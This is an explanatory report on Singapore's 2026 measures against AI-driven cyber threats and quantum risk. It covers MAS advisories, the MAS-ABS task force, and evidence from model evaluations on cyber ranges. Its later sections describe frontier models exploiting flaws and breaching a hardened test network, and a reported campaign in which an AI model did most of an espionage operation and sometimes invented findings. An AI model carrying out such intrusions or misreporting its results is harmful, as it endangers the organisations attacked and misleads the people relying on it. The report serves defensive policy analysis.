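# Singapore's 2026 measures to protect its financial sector from AI and quantum computing threats

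## What MAS announced in July 2026, and what led to it

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is the country's central bank and only financial regulator. On 28 July 2026 its managing director, Chia Der Jiun, presented the annual report to the press and warned financial institutions about criminals using artificial intelligence (AI) to improve scams and speed up cyberattacks, and about quantum computers, which are still in development but may one day break the encryption banks depend on. The same day, MAS and the banks' industry body, the Association of Banks in Singapore (ABS), announced a joint AI-Driven Cyber and Technology Risk Taskforce (ACT).

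The task force has a narrower job than the speech might suggest. In their press release, MAS and ABS (2026) assigned it the cyber and technology risks that come from AI, and mentioned neither quantum computing nor scams. Some headlines combined these topics. The full headline of CNA's *MAS flags major AI, quantum computing risks to financial institutions* (2026) included both warnings and the task force, so a reader could easily conclude that the task force would prepare banks for quantum computers too. *Singapore sets up AI taskforce to bolster financial sector against cyber threats* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, correctly tied it to AI-driven cyber threats alone. MAS is dealing with quantum risk through a separate document, on which it had opened a consultation by early November.

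### The speech

Chia's address, republished by the Bank for International Settlements as *Remarks on the MAS Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026), was mostly about growth, inflation, financial markets and MAS's own accounts. The technology warnings came near the end.

Chia started with scams. In 2025 both the number of cases and the sums lost fell for the first time since 2021, but he worried that AI lets criminals write a persuasive message for each victim and make deepfakes that imitate a real person's face or voice. MAS will therefore review how well banks' fraud-detection models work, including how well the banks use AI in them. It is also running a trial with the police, the government technology agency GovTech and five banks to see whether models trained on data from several banks and public agencies catch more scams.

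Software contains flaws, called vulnerabilities, that attackers can use. Once a flaw is found, someone can work out a method of attacking through it (an exploit), and the software's maker can write a correction (a patch), which every user must then test and install. Defenders want the patch in place before an attacker has the exploit. In the passage on cyberattacks, Chia argued that frontier AI models, the most capable general models of the day, make this harder in two ways. They find more vulnerabilities, including in software and infrastructure that many institutions share, and they cut the time between discovery and exploit from weeks to days or even hours. Institutions then have more patches to install and less time for each, but rushing is risky because an untested patch can bring down the system it is meant to protect. Chia conceded that system owners all over the world were finding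 it "very challenging" to do this volume of work quickly and well.

Chia turned last to quantum computing, placing the danger in the medium term. Chia cited expert estimates of five to ten years, along with some shorter ones, and said MAS wanted institutions to achieve "quantum resilience before the end of this decade". Scams were already costing customers money and AI was already changing the work of security teams, but the case for acting on quantum computers was based on how long the preparation takes.

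### Whom MAS supervises, and how far its documents bind

MAS is the sole regulator of financial services and administers the statutes that govern them, according to the law firm CMS in *Financial services in Singapore*. It regulates banks, insurers, capital markets firms and payment companies, so "financial institution" in a MAS document can mean a small payments start-up as well as the country's largest bank. Chia directed some of his demands only at "key" institutions, which he did not name.

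The documents that MAS issues differ a great deal in legal weight:

- A **notice** imposes legally binding requirements on a whole class of institutions, and MAS can make a breach of it a criminal offence. A directive has the same force but normally addresses a single firm.
- **Guidelines** set out principles or best practice. A firm that departs from them commits no offence and faces no civil penalty. But the degree to which it follows them may affect MAS's overall assessment of how risky it is, a point that the law firm Baker McKenzie makes in *What are the main sources of regulatory laws in your jurisdiction?*. A firm that its supervisor considers risky can expect closer attention, so guidelines have more pull than their legal status implies.
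- A **circular** has no legal effect. MAS sends it to particular firms for their information or puts it on its website.

The term **advisory** describes a document's purpose, not a separate class in this scheme. MAS may issue an advisory as a circular, as it did on 20 February 2024 with its first advice on quantum computing. Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes advisory on addressing cybersecurity risks associated with quantum* (2024) lists it as Circular No. MAS/TCRS/2024/01, addressed to the chief executives of all financial institutions. Its measures were suggestions for firms to read as a supplement to the relevant notices and guidelines, according to Linklaters' *Managing Cybersecurity Risks Associated with Quantum*.

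"Supervisory expectations", a phrase that recurs through 2026, means what a regulator tells firms it will look for when it examines them. It is not a class of document either, since MAS has used the phrase both for guidelines and for a proposed circular. Anyone judging whether a bank has complied should first find out which kind of document contains the expectation.

Chia said MAS was also consulting on binding rules, in the form of amendments to its Notices on Technology Risk Management. These would require institutions to follow sound practice in areas such as tracking IT assets, monitoring systems continuously, and backing up and recovering data. The amendments are not specific to AI, but they cover much of the groundwork for defending against AI threats, because a bank must know which servers it has before it can patch them.

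The larger banks also have to consider the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA), which oversees the security of computer systems that essential services in all sectors depend on. Owners of these systems, legally termed critical information infrastructure (CII), have legal duties to CSA, so a bank that owns CII must satisfy both MAS and CSA.

### From April to July

MAS had already warned about AI in two circulars, from 2024 and 2025, which the Ministry of Law's *Cyber Risks Associated with Generative Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* links to. The pace quickened in April 2026 because of Claude Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic was testing with about 50 companies. The model had reportedly found flaws in major browsers and operating systems, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Cybersecurity alert in Spore as Claude maker Anthropic tests new AI model*. Anthropic held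 back a wider release after finding that the model could discover security holes that had gone unnoticed for years, according to a Bloomberg story in Free Malaysia Today, *Singapore urges banks to fix security gaps amid Mythos AI fears*.

CSA acted first, issuing its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) to organisations of every kind on 15 April. The advisory did not name Mythos. CSA wrote that frontier models could "reportedly" cut the time needed to find a vulnerability and build an exploit from months to hours, but that it had no indications so far of anyone misusing the capability. The advice was therefore precautionary, and most of the immediate steps were ones a careful organisation would have taken anyway, such as patching serious flaws in internet-facing systems, requiring a second proof of identity from administrators, and taking poorly protected test systems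 offline.

Two days later, on 17 April, MAS sent its own advisory to all financial institutions. Waystone's *MAS Advisory on AI-Driven Threats* (2026), a summary by a compliance consultancy, attributes the advisory to the launch of Mythos and OpenAI's release of GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model adapted for defensive security work. MAS expected other companies to produce similar models and cautioned that access to them might not stay restricted. The advisory asked firms to check their basic defences, patch faster and use AI more in their own security.

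Regulators elsewhere were discussing the same risks. In April the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called Wall Street's bank leaders to an urgent meeting about the risks from Mythos, Free Malaysia Today reported. On 27 April the director of ABS, Ong-Ang Ai Boon, said that the association was working with its members to monitor threats, share intelligence and coordinate the response, according to Reuters' *Association of Banks in Singapore monitoring potential threats from frontier AI models* (2026). The task force would later do much the same work.

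In early May the matter went up to chief executives and boards. Oh (2026), in *MAS, bank CEOs convene over AI cyberthreats*, reported on 6 May that MAS had met the heads of major financial institutions to discuss AI-enabled attacks, without giving the day of the meeting. On 5 May CSA wrote to the boards and senior leaders of all CII owners. The letter's signatory, Commissioner of Cybersecurity David Koh, warned that the assumptions on which organisations had designed their controls and incident plans "may no longer be valid", and CSA asked each board to commission a review. The review was to establish whether the organisation:

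- counts AI-enabled threats in its risk assessments
- can see all its critical systems and its dependence on outside suppliers
- fixes flaws and responds to incidents fast enough
- governs its own AI tools properly
- could use AI more in its defence.

Where a board found gaps, it was to expect a repair plan from management and, if necessary, spend more.

Members of Parliament asked about Mythos on the same day. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, replied that the government did not have access to the model and knew of no local bank that did. Singapore's authorities were therefore relying then on what others told them about it, including partners who had access. According to Oh, Tan called Mythos part of "a continuum rather than a step change", said that OpenAI's more widely available GPT-5.5 already had comparable abilities in cybersecurity, and expected open-source models to catch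 up within months. On this view, Anthropic's restrictions on access mattered little, since attackers would soon have something similar. Tan said the government regarded the danger as an amplification of an existing risk to the financial system rather than a new category of risk.

The task force also dates from May. MAS and ABS made it public in July, when they disclosed that its members had already been meeting for about two months.

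MAS made its first firm demand on 1 July, less than eleven weeks after the April advisory. It introduced what Chia called "a new requirement" for key institutions to carry out AI-assisted red teaming on their critical internet-facing systems. Red teaming is an authorised mock attack on one's own systems to find weak points. The institutions must use advanced AI models to look for ways criminals could disrupt critical services or reach sensitive customer data. Chia did not say what kind of instrument carries the requirement. A notice or directive would be legally binding, while a circular would rely on MAS's power as supervisor.

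On 30 June, CSA (2026) also released its report on the year's threats, in which it said attackers were increasingly using AI. On 16 July it published a handbook on replacing the cryptography that a quantum computer could break. The trade site PostQuantum (2026) reports that CII owners must submit a migration plan to CSA by 31 March 2027. A bank with critical systems therefore had a quantum deadline from CSA before MAS had proposed any of its own.

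### What has followed since July

Chia said MAS would "soon" issue supervisory expectations under which key institutions must assess their defences against AI-enabled attacks and submit action plans. The plans should be based on a framework for assessing risk and cover an institution's ability to find and patch vulnerabilities at scale, test system changes before making them, and restore critical services after a disruption. He said MAS would also issue expectations for quantum computing, with milestones and timelines, later in the year.

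As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that MAS has issued the first of these. The institutions may already have it, because MAS can write to them directly without publishing the text. But outsiders cannot yet check a bank's action plan against a published standard.

On 7 October MAS issued guidelines on AI risk management. These are separate from the missing document, though Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) also describes them as setting out supervisory expectations. They cover the AI that firms use themselves, including AI from outside suppliers, rather than attackers' AI, and deal with who is accountable for it and how the firm manages its risks from design to retirement. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions in proportion to their risks and take effect on 7 October 2027. Benicia Tan's *MAS rolls out AI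 risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) reports that MAS also intends to ask the sector in 2027 what further guidance it would find useful on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

MAS has made more progress on its quantum promise. Its *Consultation Paper on Quantum-Safe Migration Guidance and Timelines for the Financial Sector* (2026) was online by 6 November and seeks comments on a proposed circular with "indicative milestones and completion timelines". A circular is MAS's lightest instrument, although the quantum-safe migration may be the longest job on the list.

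After a rise in reported cyber incidents, CSA urged all organisations on 13 November to strengthen their defences immediately, according to its *Advisories*. The rise alone is not evidence that AI played a part in the incidents.

### The tasks and where they stand

| Who must act | What MAS asks | Instrument | Date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All financial institutions | Check basic defences, patch faster, use AI to find vulnerabilities | Advisory | 17 April 2026 | Current advice |
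| Key institutions | AI-assisted red teaming of critical internet-facing systems | "Requirement"; Chia named no instrument | 1 July 2026 | Introduced; MAS plans to share the lessons with the industry |
| Key institutions | Assess defences against AI-enabled attacks and submit action plans | Supervisory expectations | Promised "soon" on 28 July 2026 | No public sign that MAS has issued them |
| Banks | Strengthen fraud detection and controls against AI-enabled scams | Review by MAS; no separate instrument named | 28 July 2026 | Results of the data-sharing trial due in 2027 |
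| All financial institutions | Manage the risks of their own AI, including AI from suppliers | Guidelines | 7 October 2026 | Published; effective 7 October 2027 |
| Financial institutions | List the cryptography they use, decide what to replace first, build the skills and governance to do it | Proposed circular | Promised 28 July 2026; consultation online by 6 November | Proposal under consultation |

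## What the task force does and how to judge it

Every demand in the table above came from MAS, as the task force has no power to impose any. The task force launched in July, and as of early December 2026 there is no public sign that it has produced guidance, trial results or a timetable, though it may be circulating material privately. For now, outsiders can judge it only by its members and its promises, but they can decide in advance what would count as good work.

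### The members

MAS and ABS named eight member organisations, including themselves, which had been meeting since May. They wrote that the task force "includes" these eight, so the list may be incomplete. They did not name a chair. According to Chia, the organisations have sent senior technology and cybersecurity leaders. Together, the members run much of the infrastructure that moves money around Singapore.

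| Member | What it runs | How a failure could spread |
|---|---|---|
| MAS | MEPS+, the system through which banks make large payments to one another | A bank that does not receive money it expects may be unable to make its own payments |
| ABS | Joint work among the banks, which it represents | Payments would continue, but banks would lose a way of coordinating their response |
| DBS, OCBC and UOB | The three largest local banks | Their customers could not pay anyone, including customers of other banks |
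| Singapore Exchange (SGX) | The stock exchange, a derivatives market and the clearing houses that guarantee trades | Brokers and investors could not sell or settle while prices moved elsewhere |
| Network for Electronic Transfers (NETS) | The domestic debit card network | Shops would lose a common way of taking payment, whichever bank the customer uses |
| Banking Computer Services (BCS) | Clearing for GIRO, which handles salaries and regular bills, and FAST, which handles near-instant transfers | Transfers between banks would back up even if every bank's own systems worked |

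In October 2023, a cooling fault at one data centre disrupted both DBS and Citibank, and about 2.5 million payments and cash machine transactions failed. That was an accident, but an attacker who found a flaw in technology that several banks share might do similar damage. Since August 2025, however, customers have been able to keep making contactless NETS payments, up to a limit, while their bank's systems are down. Chia said MAS was working with major banks on something similar for digital payments.

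Singapore now has another task force with a similar job, which CNA covered on 14 October in *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce* lists it as one of three initiatives, alongside a guide to testing AI agents and an accreditation scheme for testing firms. The guide comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates telecoms and media. The October task force appears to be a separate body, so its output should not count as the work of MAS and ABS.

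### Sharing experience

The members plan to share "AI cybersecurity use cases and experience" across the industry and bring in outside experts. A use case here is a task that a security team gives an AI tool, such as checking code for flaws or sorting through thousands of alerts.

To learn much from another bank's experience with a tool, a bank needs to know which model the other bank used, how much of the bank's code the model had access to, how many of its findings were real and how long staff spent checking them. Suppose a tool reports 1,000 possible flaws and 900 are false alarms. If each false alarm takes half an hour to dismiss, skilled staff spend 450 hours on them, and the 100 real flaws may go unrepaired in the meantime. A useful write-up would give figures like these, so that another bank could repeat the exercise or decide against it. It would also cover failures, which banks may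 be reluctant to describe in front of their regulator. This part of the work will have failed if members share only their successes or keep the lessons within the group.

Use cases differ from threat intelligence, which is information about who is attacking, how, and what traces they leave. MAS and ABS did not list threat intelligence among the task force's jobs, but banks already have other channels for it, including ABS. In October 2025 the government said it would share classified intelligence with organisations in critical sectors, including finance, for the first time. It made the announcement after uncovering attacks on critical infrastructure by a group known as UNC3886, according to The Star's *Singapore gov't to share classified threat intelligence with critical sectors* (2025).

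The task force could usefully settle in advance who tells whom, and when, if a bank's AI tool finds a flaw in software that other banks also run. The bank should tell the software's maker, and the other banks would want to know at once, but each additional person who knows before a patch exists makes a leak more likely.

### Trials of AI tools

The task force will also run proof-of-concept trials, which are small tests of whether a tool works, done before anyone spends heavily on it. A good trial starts with a written question. The testers then run the new tool and the bank's current methods on the same system, and the bank afterwards adopts or rejects the tool.

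It's hard to measure what a tool misses, because nobody knows how many flaws a real system contains. Testers can instead plant known flaws in a copy of the system and count how many the tool finds. If they plant 20, and the AI tool finds 15 while the existing scanner finds 9, the bank has a fair comparison, at least for flaws of that kind. Testers should also record whether the tool disrupted anything and whether it sent confidential code to an outside company.

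MAS has shown with its separate trial of scam detection that a regulator can disclose details of work still in progress. Chia gave the number of banks, the question the trial is meant to answer and the year its findings are due. He also said that whether the industry should build a shared utility to pool data depends on those findings. MAS and ABS have published no such details for the task force's trials.

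AI companies release new models every few months, so a year-long trial may end with a verdict on a model that has already been replaced. A bank without access to the strongest models might also be testing its defences with weaker tools than its attackers will have. Local banks apparently had no access to Mythos in May. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) says the government was by then piloting its own AI security tools and planned to extend them to more agencies and CII owners when they were ready. The task force could start with those tools.

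A trial succeeds if it leads a bank to adopt a good tool or reject a bad one, and fails if it ends in a presentation without a decision.

### Guidance on controls

The members' remaining job is to write guidance on detecting, preventing and responding to AI-enabled attacks. One way to judge the guidance is whether two auditors, working separately, would agree on whether a bank follows it. They could easily disagree about "patch promptly", but would be less likely to disagree about "patch serious flaws in internet-facing systems within three days, or take the system offline". Three days is only an example. The right deadline depends on how long a bank needs to test a patch safely, and a small firm may need a different way to achieve the same result.

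In March 2026 MAS released a toolkit on managing AI risk, including a handbook on putting it into practice, and four days later ABS published a handbook on guardrails for generative AI, according to Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*. Those documents cover the AI that firms use themselves rather than the task force's subject, but the task force's guidance should be at least as detailed.

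MAS has said it will require key institutions to submit action plans against AI-enabled attacks. If the guidance comes out after the banks have written their plans, they will have to revise the plans or ignore the guidance. The guidance would also be of little use if it only repeated MAS's April advisory.

### What only MAS can do

Banks can ignore the task force's advice, but MAS can impose binding requirements, inspect firms and penalise them. For example, financial institutions must report incidents to MAS under a range of laws, notices and other instruments, and MAS revised the reporting template this year (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *MAS issues circular on financial institution incident reporting*, 2026). MAS also requires the AI-assisted red teaming that began in July. After a series of outages at DBS, a task force member, MAS barred the bank in November 2023 from making non-essential IT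 changes or acquiring new businesses for six months.

CSA has its own powers over CII owners. MDDI told Parliament that CSA can direct them and enforce its directions, and that it was reviewing their obligations in light of faster attacks.

The task force therefore deserves no credit for the red teaming requirement, or for the October guidelines on AI risk, which Xinhua reported as MAS's work. Its own advice could still gain force over time if MAS copies a recommended control into a notice, or if MAS examiners start asking banks why they have not adopted it. A compliance officer would be wise to read the guidance as a clue to what MAS considers good practice, even though it carries no penalty.

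### Objections

Several objections arise from the July announcement itself. They are inferences from what MAS and ABS published, not the complaints of a named critic.

The most obvious criticism is that the named members include no insurer, broker, foreign bank or small firm. Foreign banks do have some representation through ABS, which represents more than 100 local and foreign banks and other institutions, according to Reuters. But a bank represented only by its trade body is still worse placed than one whose own engineers attend, and ABS's presence does not help insurers. The private membership also looks fairly narrow, since DBS, OCBC and UOB own NETS.

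The case for a small task force is that it works faster and that its members run the systems whose failure would hurt the most people. These are good reasons to start with those members, but weaker reasons to leave out small firms, which have fewer specialists and probably need the help more. Rajah & Tann note that insurers and capital market firms contributed to MAS's March toolkit, so MAS knows how to involve them. The simplest remedy would be to publish whatever is safe to publish and send the rest to every supervised firm.

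The named members also include no cloud provider or software maker, although banks depend on both. The task force plans to consult outside experts. Separately, MAS consulted in March on guidelines that would raise its expectations for how institutions manage risks from their suppliers, Chia said.

MAS and ABS also set no deadlines or measures of success. The task force's members have had about seven months, long enough to agree on a list of planned documents with dates. MAS and ABS might object that the threat changes too quickly for a fixed programme and that publishing details of bank defences would help attackers. The risk of helping attackers justifies keeping test results secret, but criminals would learn almost nothing from a list of documents and dates.

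Some measures would be simple to collect:

- how many days members take to patch serious flaws, compared with May
- how many trials ended in a decision to adopt or reject a tool
- how many firms outside the task force received its guidance and used it
- how long a warning from one member takes to reach the others.

MAS could also publish totals from the incident reports it already receives, though a rise might only mean that banks have got better at noticing attacks.

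A more difficult objection is that MAS sits on the task force with firms it supervises. MAS might become reluctant to criticise controls that it helped to write, or the banks might keep quiet about their weaknesses for fear that inspectors will use what they disclose. The argument for the arrangement is that MAS needs to know what the banks' engineers know, and the engineers need to know what MAS will accept. The DBS case is some evidence that MAS will still punish a bank it works closely with, but that does not reassure banks that they can speak frankly. To reassure them, MAS would need to state whether its supervisors may use what members disclose, which the July announcement does not do.

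Lin William Cong, a finance professor at Nanyang Technological University (NTU), made a broader criticism of cyber exercises in general in NTU's *Anthropic’s Mythos is a warning shot* (2026), written on 21 April, before the task force existed. Cong argued that these exercises mostly check whether one firm can recover from one defined attack, whereas financial shocks spread through people's reactions, "like panic in a crowd". He wants MAS to simulate the whole system, including customers who react when a payment app fails, attackers who change tactics, and the regional banks and companies that send transactions through Singapore. The simulation would trace a disruption through MEPS+ and FAST.

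Cong has an interest here, since NTU has built prototypes of these simulations. He also somewhat understates what exists, because ABS and MAS have for many years run industry-wide exercises, called Raffles, that have included cyberattacks. Still, a simulation can run thousands of variations, whereas an exercise rehearses one script. The simulation's results depend on its assumptions about human behaviour, which are hard to check because nobody has data on a severe AI-driven attack on a payment system. MAS and ABS mentioned neither exercises nor simulations in the task force's remit. Adding them would make sense, because the members include the operators of both systems that Cong named.

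### How other countries compare

The American response in April began, like Singapore's, with officials meeting the heads of the banks. Cong describes the American meeting without mentioning any demands on them. MAS convened the banks' chief executives to "drive collective action", as MDDI put it, then set up a standing group of technical staff and added the red teaming requirement. A meeting of chief executives can free up money and attention quickly, but a task force is useful because somebody still has to decide how to use them.

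The Bank of England has warned that existing rules may not suit increasingly autonomous AI systems, according to FStech's *Singapore’s central bank launches AI risk taskforce*. That concern is closer to the subject of MAS's October guidelines than to the task force's. The task force's nearest British equivalent is an older body, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which the Bank of England and the trade body UK Finance jointly chair. Through it, the authorities and financial firms prepare for disruptions together. Its guidance is voluntary and does not count as regulation. The Bank of England also runs regular simulation exercises for the whole sector. Britain has therefore accepted the same closeness between regulator and firms, but has been more explicit about the status of the resulting advice.

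FStech reported that Mythos also alarmed the European Central Bank. Euro-area banks were already subject to the Digital Operational Resilience Act, an EU regulation that has applied since January 2025. It requires institutions selected by regulators, generally the larger ones, to undergo realistic attack tests at least every three years, and it allows firms to share threat information under agreed safeguards. This testing duty is firmer than anything the Singapore task force can create. But the three-year minimum was set when attackers needed weeks to turn a flaw into an exploit, and a bank that tested only that often would learn little about its defences against the latest models.

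## How strong the evidence is that AI has made cyberattacks more dangerous

MAS's demands for faster patching and AI-assisted red teaming depend on the claims in Chia's July speech that frontier AI models find many more vulnerabilities and cut the time between discovery and exploit from weeks to days or even hours. MAS and ABS also said, when they announced the task force, that such models can automate attacks at scale.

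The evidence for the first claim is strong. The second claim covers two changes. The fall from weeks to days mostly happened before these models existed, and the fall to hours is well supported by tests but less so by real attacks. Evidence of harm has also lagged well behind evidence of what the models can do. British officials reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks only in November 2026, and the attackers were using old weaknesses.

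### More vulnerabilities

The first evidence was Anthropic's own results for Claude Mythos. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, a notice from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, reports that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic also says Mythos can find zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't know about and hasn't patched, and turn them into working exploits. Anthropic benefits if its model looks powerful, and a bank can't tell from the total how many of the flaws an attacker could reach in practice.

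Tests of later models make the claim easier to believe. Irregular, a security company, worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges involving real, current software and hardware. Nobody had planted flaws for the model to find. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the challenges, against 34 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Along the way it found several zero-days:

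- A flaw in a widely used open-source database let an attacker who could reach the server over the network run commands on it. Many firms run the same database, so one such flaw could expose several banks at once.
- A flaw in a common browser let an attacker run code, but the testers had switched off a protective layer that ordinary users have. A real attacker would need a second flaw.
- On an up-to-date phone, an app with permission only to read text messages could also change or delete them.

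Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group. GPT-6 Astra did better on "Hard" challenges (39%) than on "Medium" ones (30%), so Irregular's advance predictions of difficulty were rough. Both models faced the same challenges, so the comparison between them doesn't depend on those predictions.

Software makers' patches are better evidence than laboratory results, because a maker has little reason to invent flaws in its own product. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports on a speech by Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Horne said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers run, had patched more than a thousand in a month. The Linux figure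 includes many flaws that no attacker would bother with, because the maintainers count almost any bug fix with a possible security effect.

Finding more software flaws doesn't necessarily mean more danger, since everyone is safer if the maker finds a flaw first and users install the patch in time.

### From weeks to hours

Singapore's officials have given several figures for how much faster AI makes attackers, and the figures measure different things.

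| Who | What they timed | Before | With frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSA, April 2026 | Finding a flaw and building an exploit | Months | Hours (reportedly) |
| Tan, May 2026 | Finding a flaw | Weeks | Hours or minutes |
| Chia, July 2026 | Going from discovery to an exploit | Weeks | Days or hours |

Tan's figure, which Oh reported, is about flaws that used to occupy expert teams. All of these could be true at once, but a bank's patching team needs to know how long it has between a patch's release and an attack, and none of these quite measures that.

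Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, found in *How Low Can You Go?* (2024) that the average time attackers took to exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and then to five days in 2023. The average covers only flaws known to have been exploited, so it excludes the far larger number that attackers ignore. The drop from weeks to days came before models as capable as Mythos, and a bank that patched its internet-facing systems once a month was already too slow in 2023.

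In a report looking ahead to 2027, the NCSC also judged that the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its use had already shrunk to days and that AI could reduce it to hours, according to City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK’s national infrastructure*. In July, Chia combined the observed fall to days with the forecast fall to hours and credited AI with both.

Evidence for the forecast has since improved. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build an exploit from a known flaw, and it scored 100%. Because the model might have seen the answers in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GPT-6 Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used far fewer tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes, a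 rough measure of its effort). It also found and exploited two unreported flaws during this test.

OpenAI, which sells the model, got these results under a special access arrangement, not with the settings that ordinary customers have. Still, building exploits from published flaws is the skill that shortens the time a bank has to patch, and the second test reasonably addressed the most obvious doubt about the first.

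### Attacks on practice networks

Exploiting one flaw rarely gets an attacker to anything valuable, because they usually have to move through several machines. Tests of single flaws don't show whether a model can do this, so the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models in two ways. In capture-the-flag challenges, the model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. In a cyber range, it has to move through a simulated company network.

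AISI tested Mythos in April on capture-the-flag tasks and a cyber range. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The range, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16.

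Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The more serious limit is that the network was weakly defended. No one was defending it, it lacked defensive tools that companies often use, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The model also started with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, vulnerable company networks by itself, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones, as most banks' networks are meant to be.

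In the following months, AISI built a harder range, Zero Energy, and published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its protections include separate zones, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automatic protection on individual machines. The NCSC reviewed the design, and AISI did not deliberately add a way in. AISI told the models only that they had to gain administrator control of the research zone.

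| Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (weakly defended) | First Mythos version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Newer Mythos version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial systems, undefended) | First Mythos version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Newer Mythos version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished |
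| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI had taken five months to build the Zero Energy range, and that its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, admitted the institute had expected it to hold "for a lot longer". The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in model usage. GPT-6.2 Astra's median was 15.4 hours and $168, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. The models also formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

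This is the closest thing to a controlled test of CSA's claim about months and hours, and it goes a good way towards supporting it. Even so, a bank shouldn't read it as a forecast of what would happen on its own network. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists AISI's caveats, and some matter much more than others:

- **Nobody was watching.** The range had automatic protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond. A bank that monitors its network around the clock would have had some 15 hours to notice a typical run by the faster model.
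- **The outer defences had a mistake in them.** A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that faced outwards. The results therefore tell us more about what happens once an attacker is partly inside.
- **Some Windows protections were off**, including one that guards stored login secrets, because they did not work well in the simulation. The systems also lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.
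- **The network was small and unusual.** It had no cloud services, real users or old equipment. Old equipment would probably have made the attack easier, so this caveat cuts both ways.
- **The models' safeguards were off.** Customers of the public versions face controls that try to block this kind of work. Criminals who use other models may not.

Irregular wrote that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". "Hardened" can describe very different targets, which may explain why this seems to contradict AISI's result with the same model. A network that follows good practice can still contain a weak combination of settings, whereas a single product that specialists have spent years securing gives an attacker fewer places to start. A bank's network is probably more like AISI's range than Irregular's hardest targets.

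One of Irregular's smaller results is encouraging for defenders. In a set of narrower tasks, GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at finding and exploiting flaws but about the same at evasion, scoring 52% compared with its predecessor's 51%. If models improve faster at breaking in than at hiding, spending on detecting intruders should stay useful longer than spending on keeping every intruder out.

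### Attacks outside the laboratory

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-known early case. Anthropic judged that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to target about 30 organisations, including financial institutions. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. Only a few of the attempted intrusions succeeded, and the model sometimes overstated or invented findings.

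For most of 2026, officials could point to many new patches but not to a matching rise in attacks. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, warned that AI would transform cyber operations within months. In September, Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, noted that software makers had since issued patches at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Horne made the same qualification about exploitation when issuing a warning at the start of November.

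The NCSC reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had suffered incidents involving agentic frameworks, which are programs that let an AI model plan and carry out an attack step by step. Developers designed these frameworks for red teaming. One was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use that same framework.

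The two November statements can both be true. Attackers may use AI more often without the total number of attacks rising as fast, since some of them would have attacked anyway. The attacks the NCSC described did not exploit the many newly discovered flaws. The NCSC wrote that none of the weaknesses was new and that the tools gave attackers nothing that a typical attacker lacked. But attacks had become faster, more thorough and cheaper. Attackers could now find in minutes a forgotten password or an unprotected connection that might have gone unnoticed for years.

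In May, Siew (2026) suggested in *Singapore tells banks, key infrastructure operators to beef up defence* that an AI might not need an undiscovered flaw if it could keep probing until it found a known one that nobody had patched in time. This is fairly good news for the firms MAS supervises, because the NCSC believes that established good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. Current attack frameworks are also noisy enough for defenders to detect easily, though the NCSC cautioned that future ones might be stealthier.

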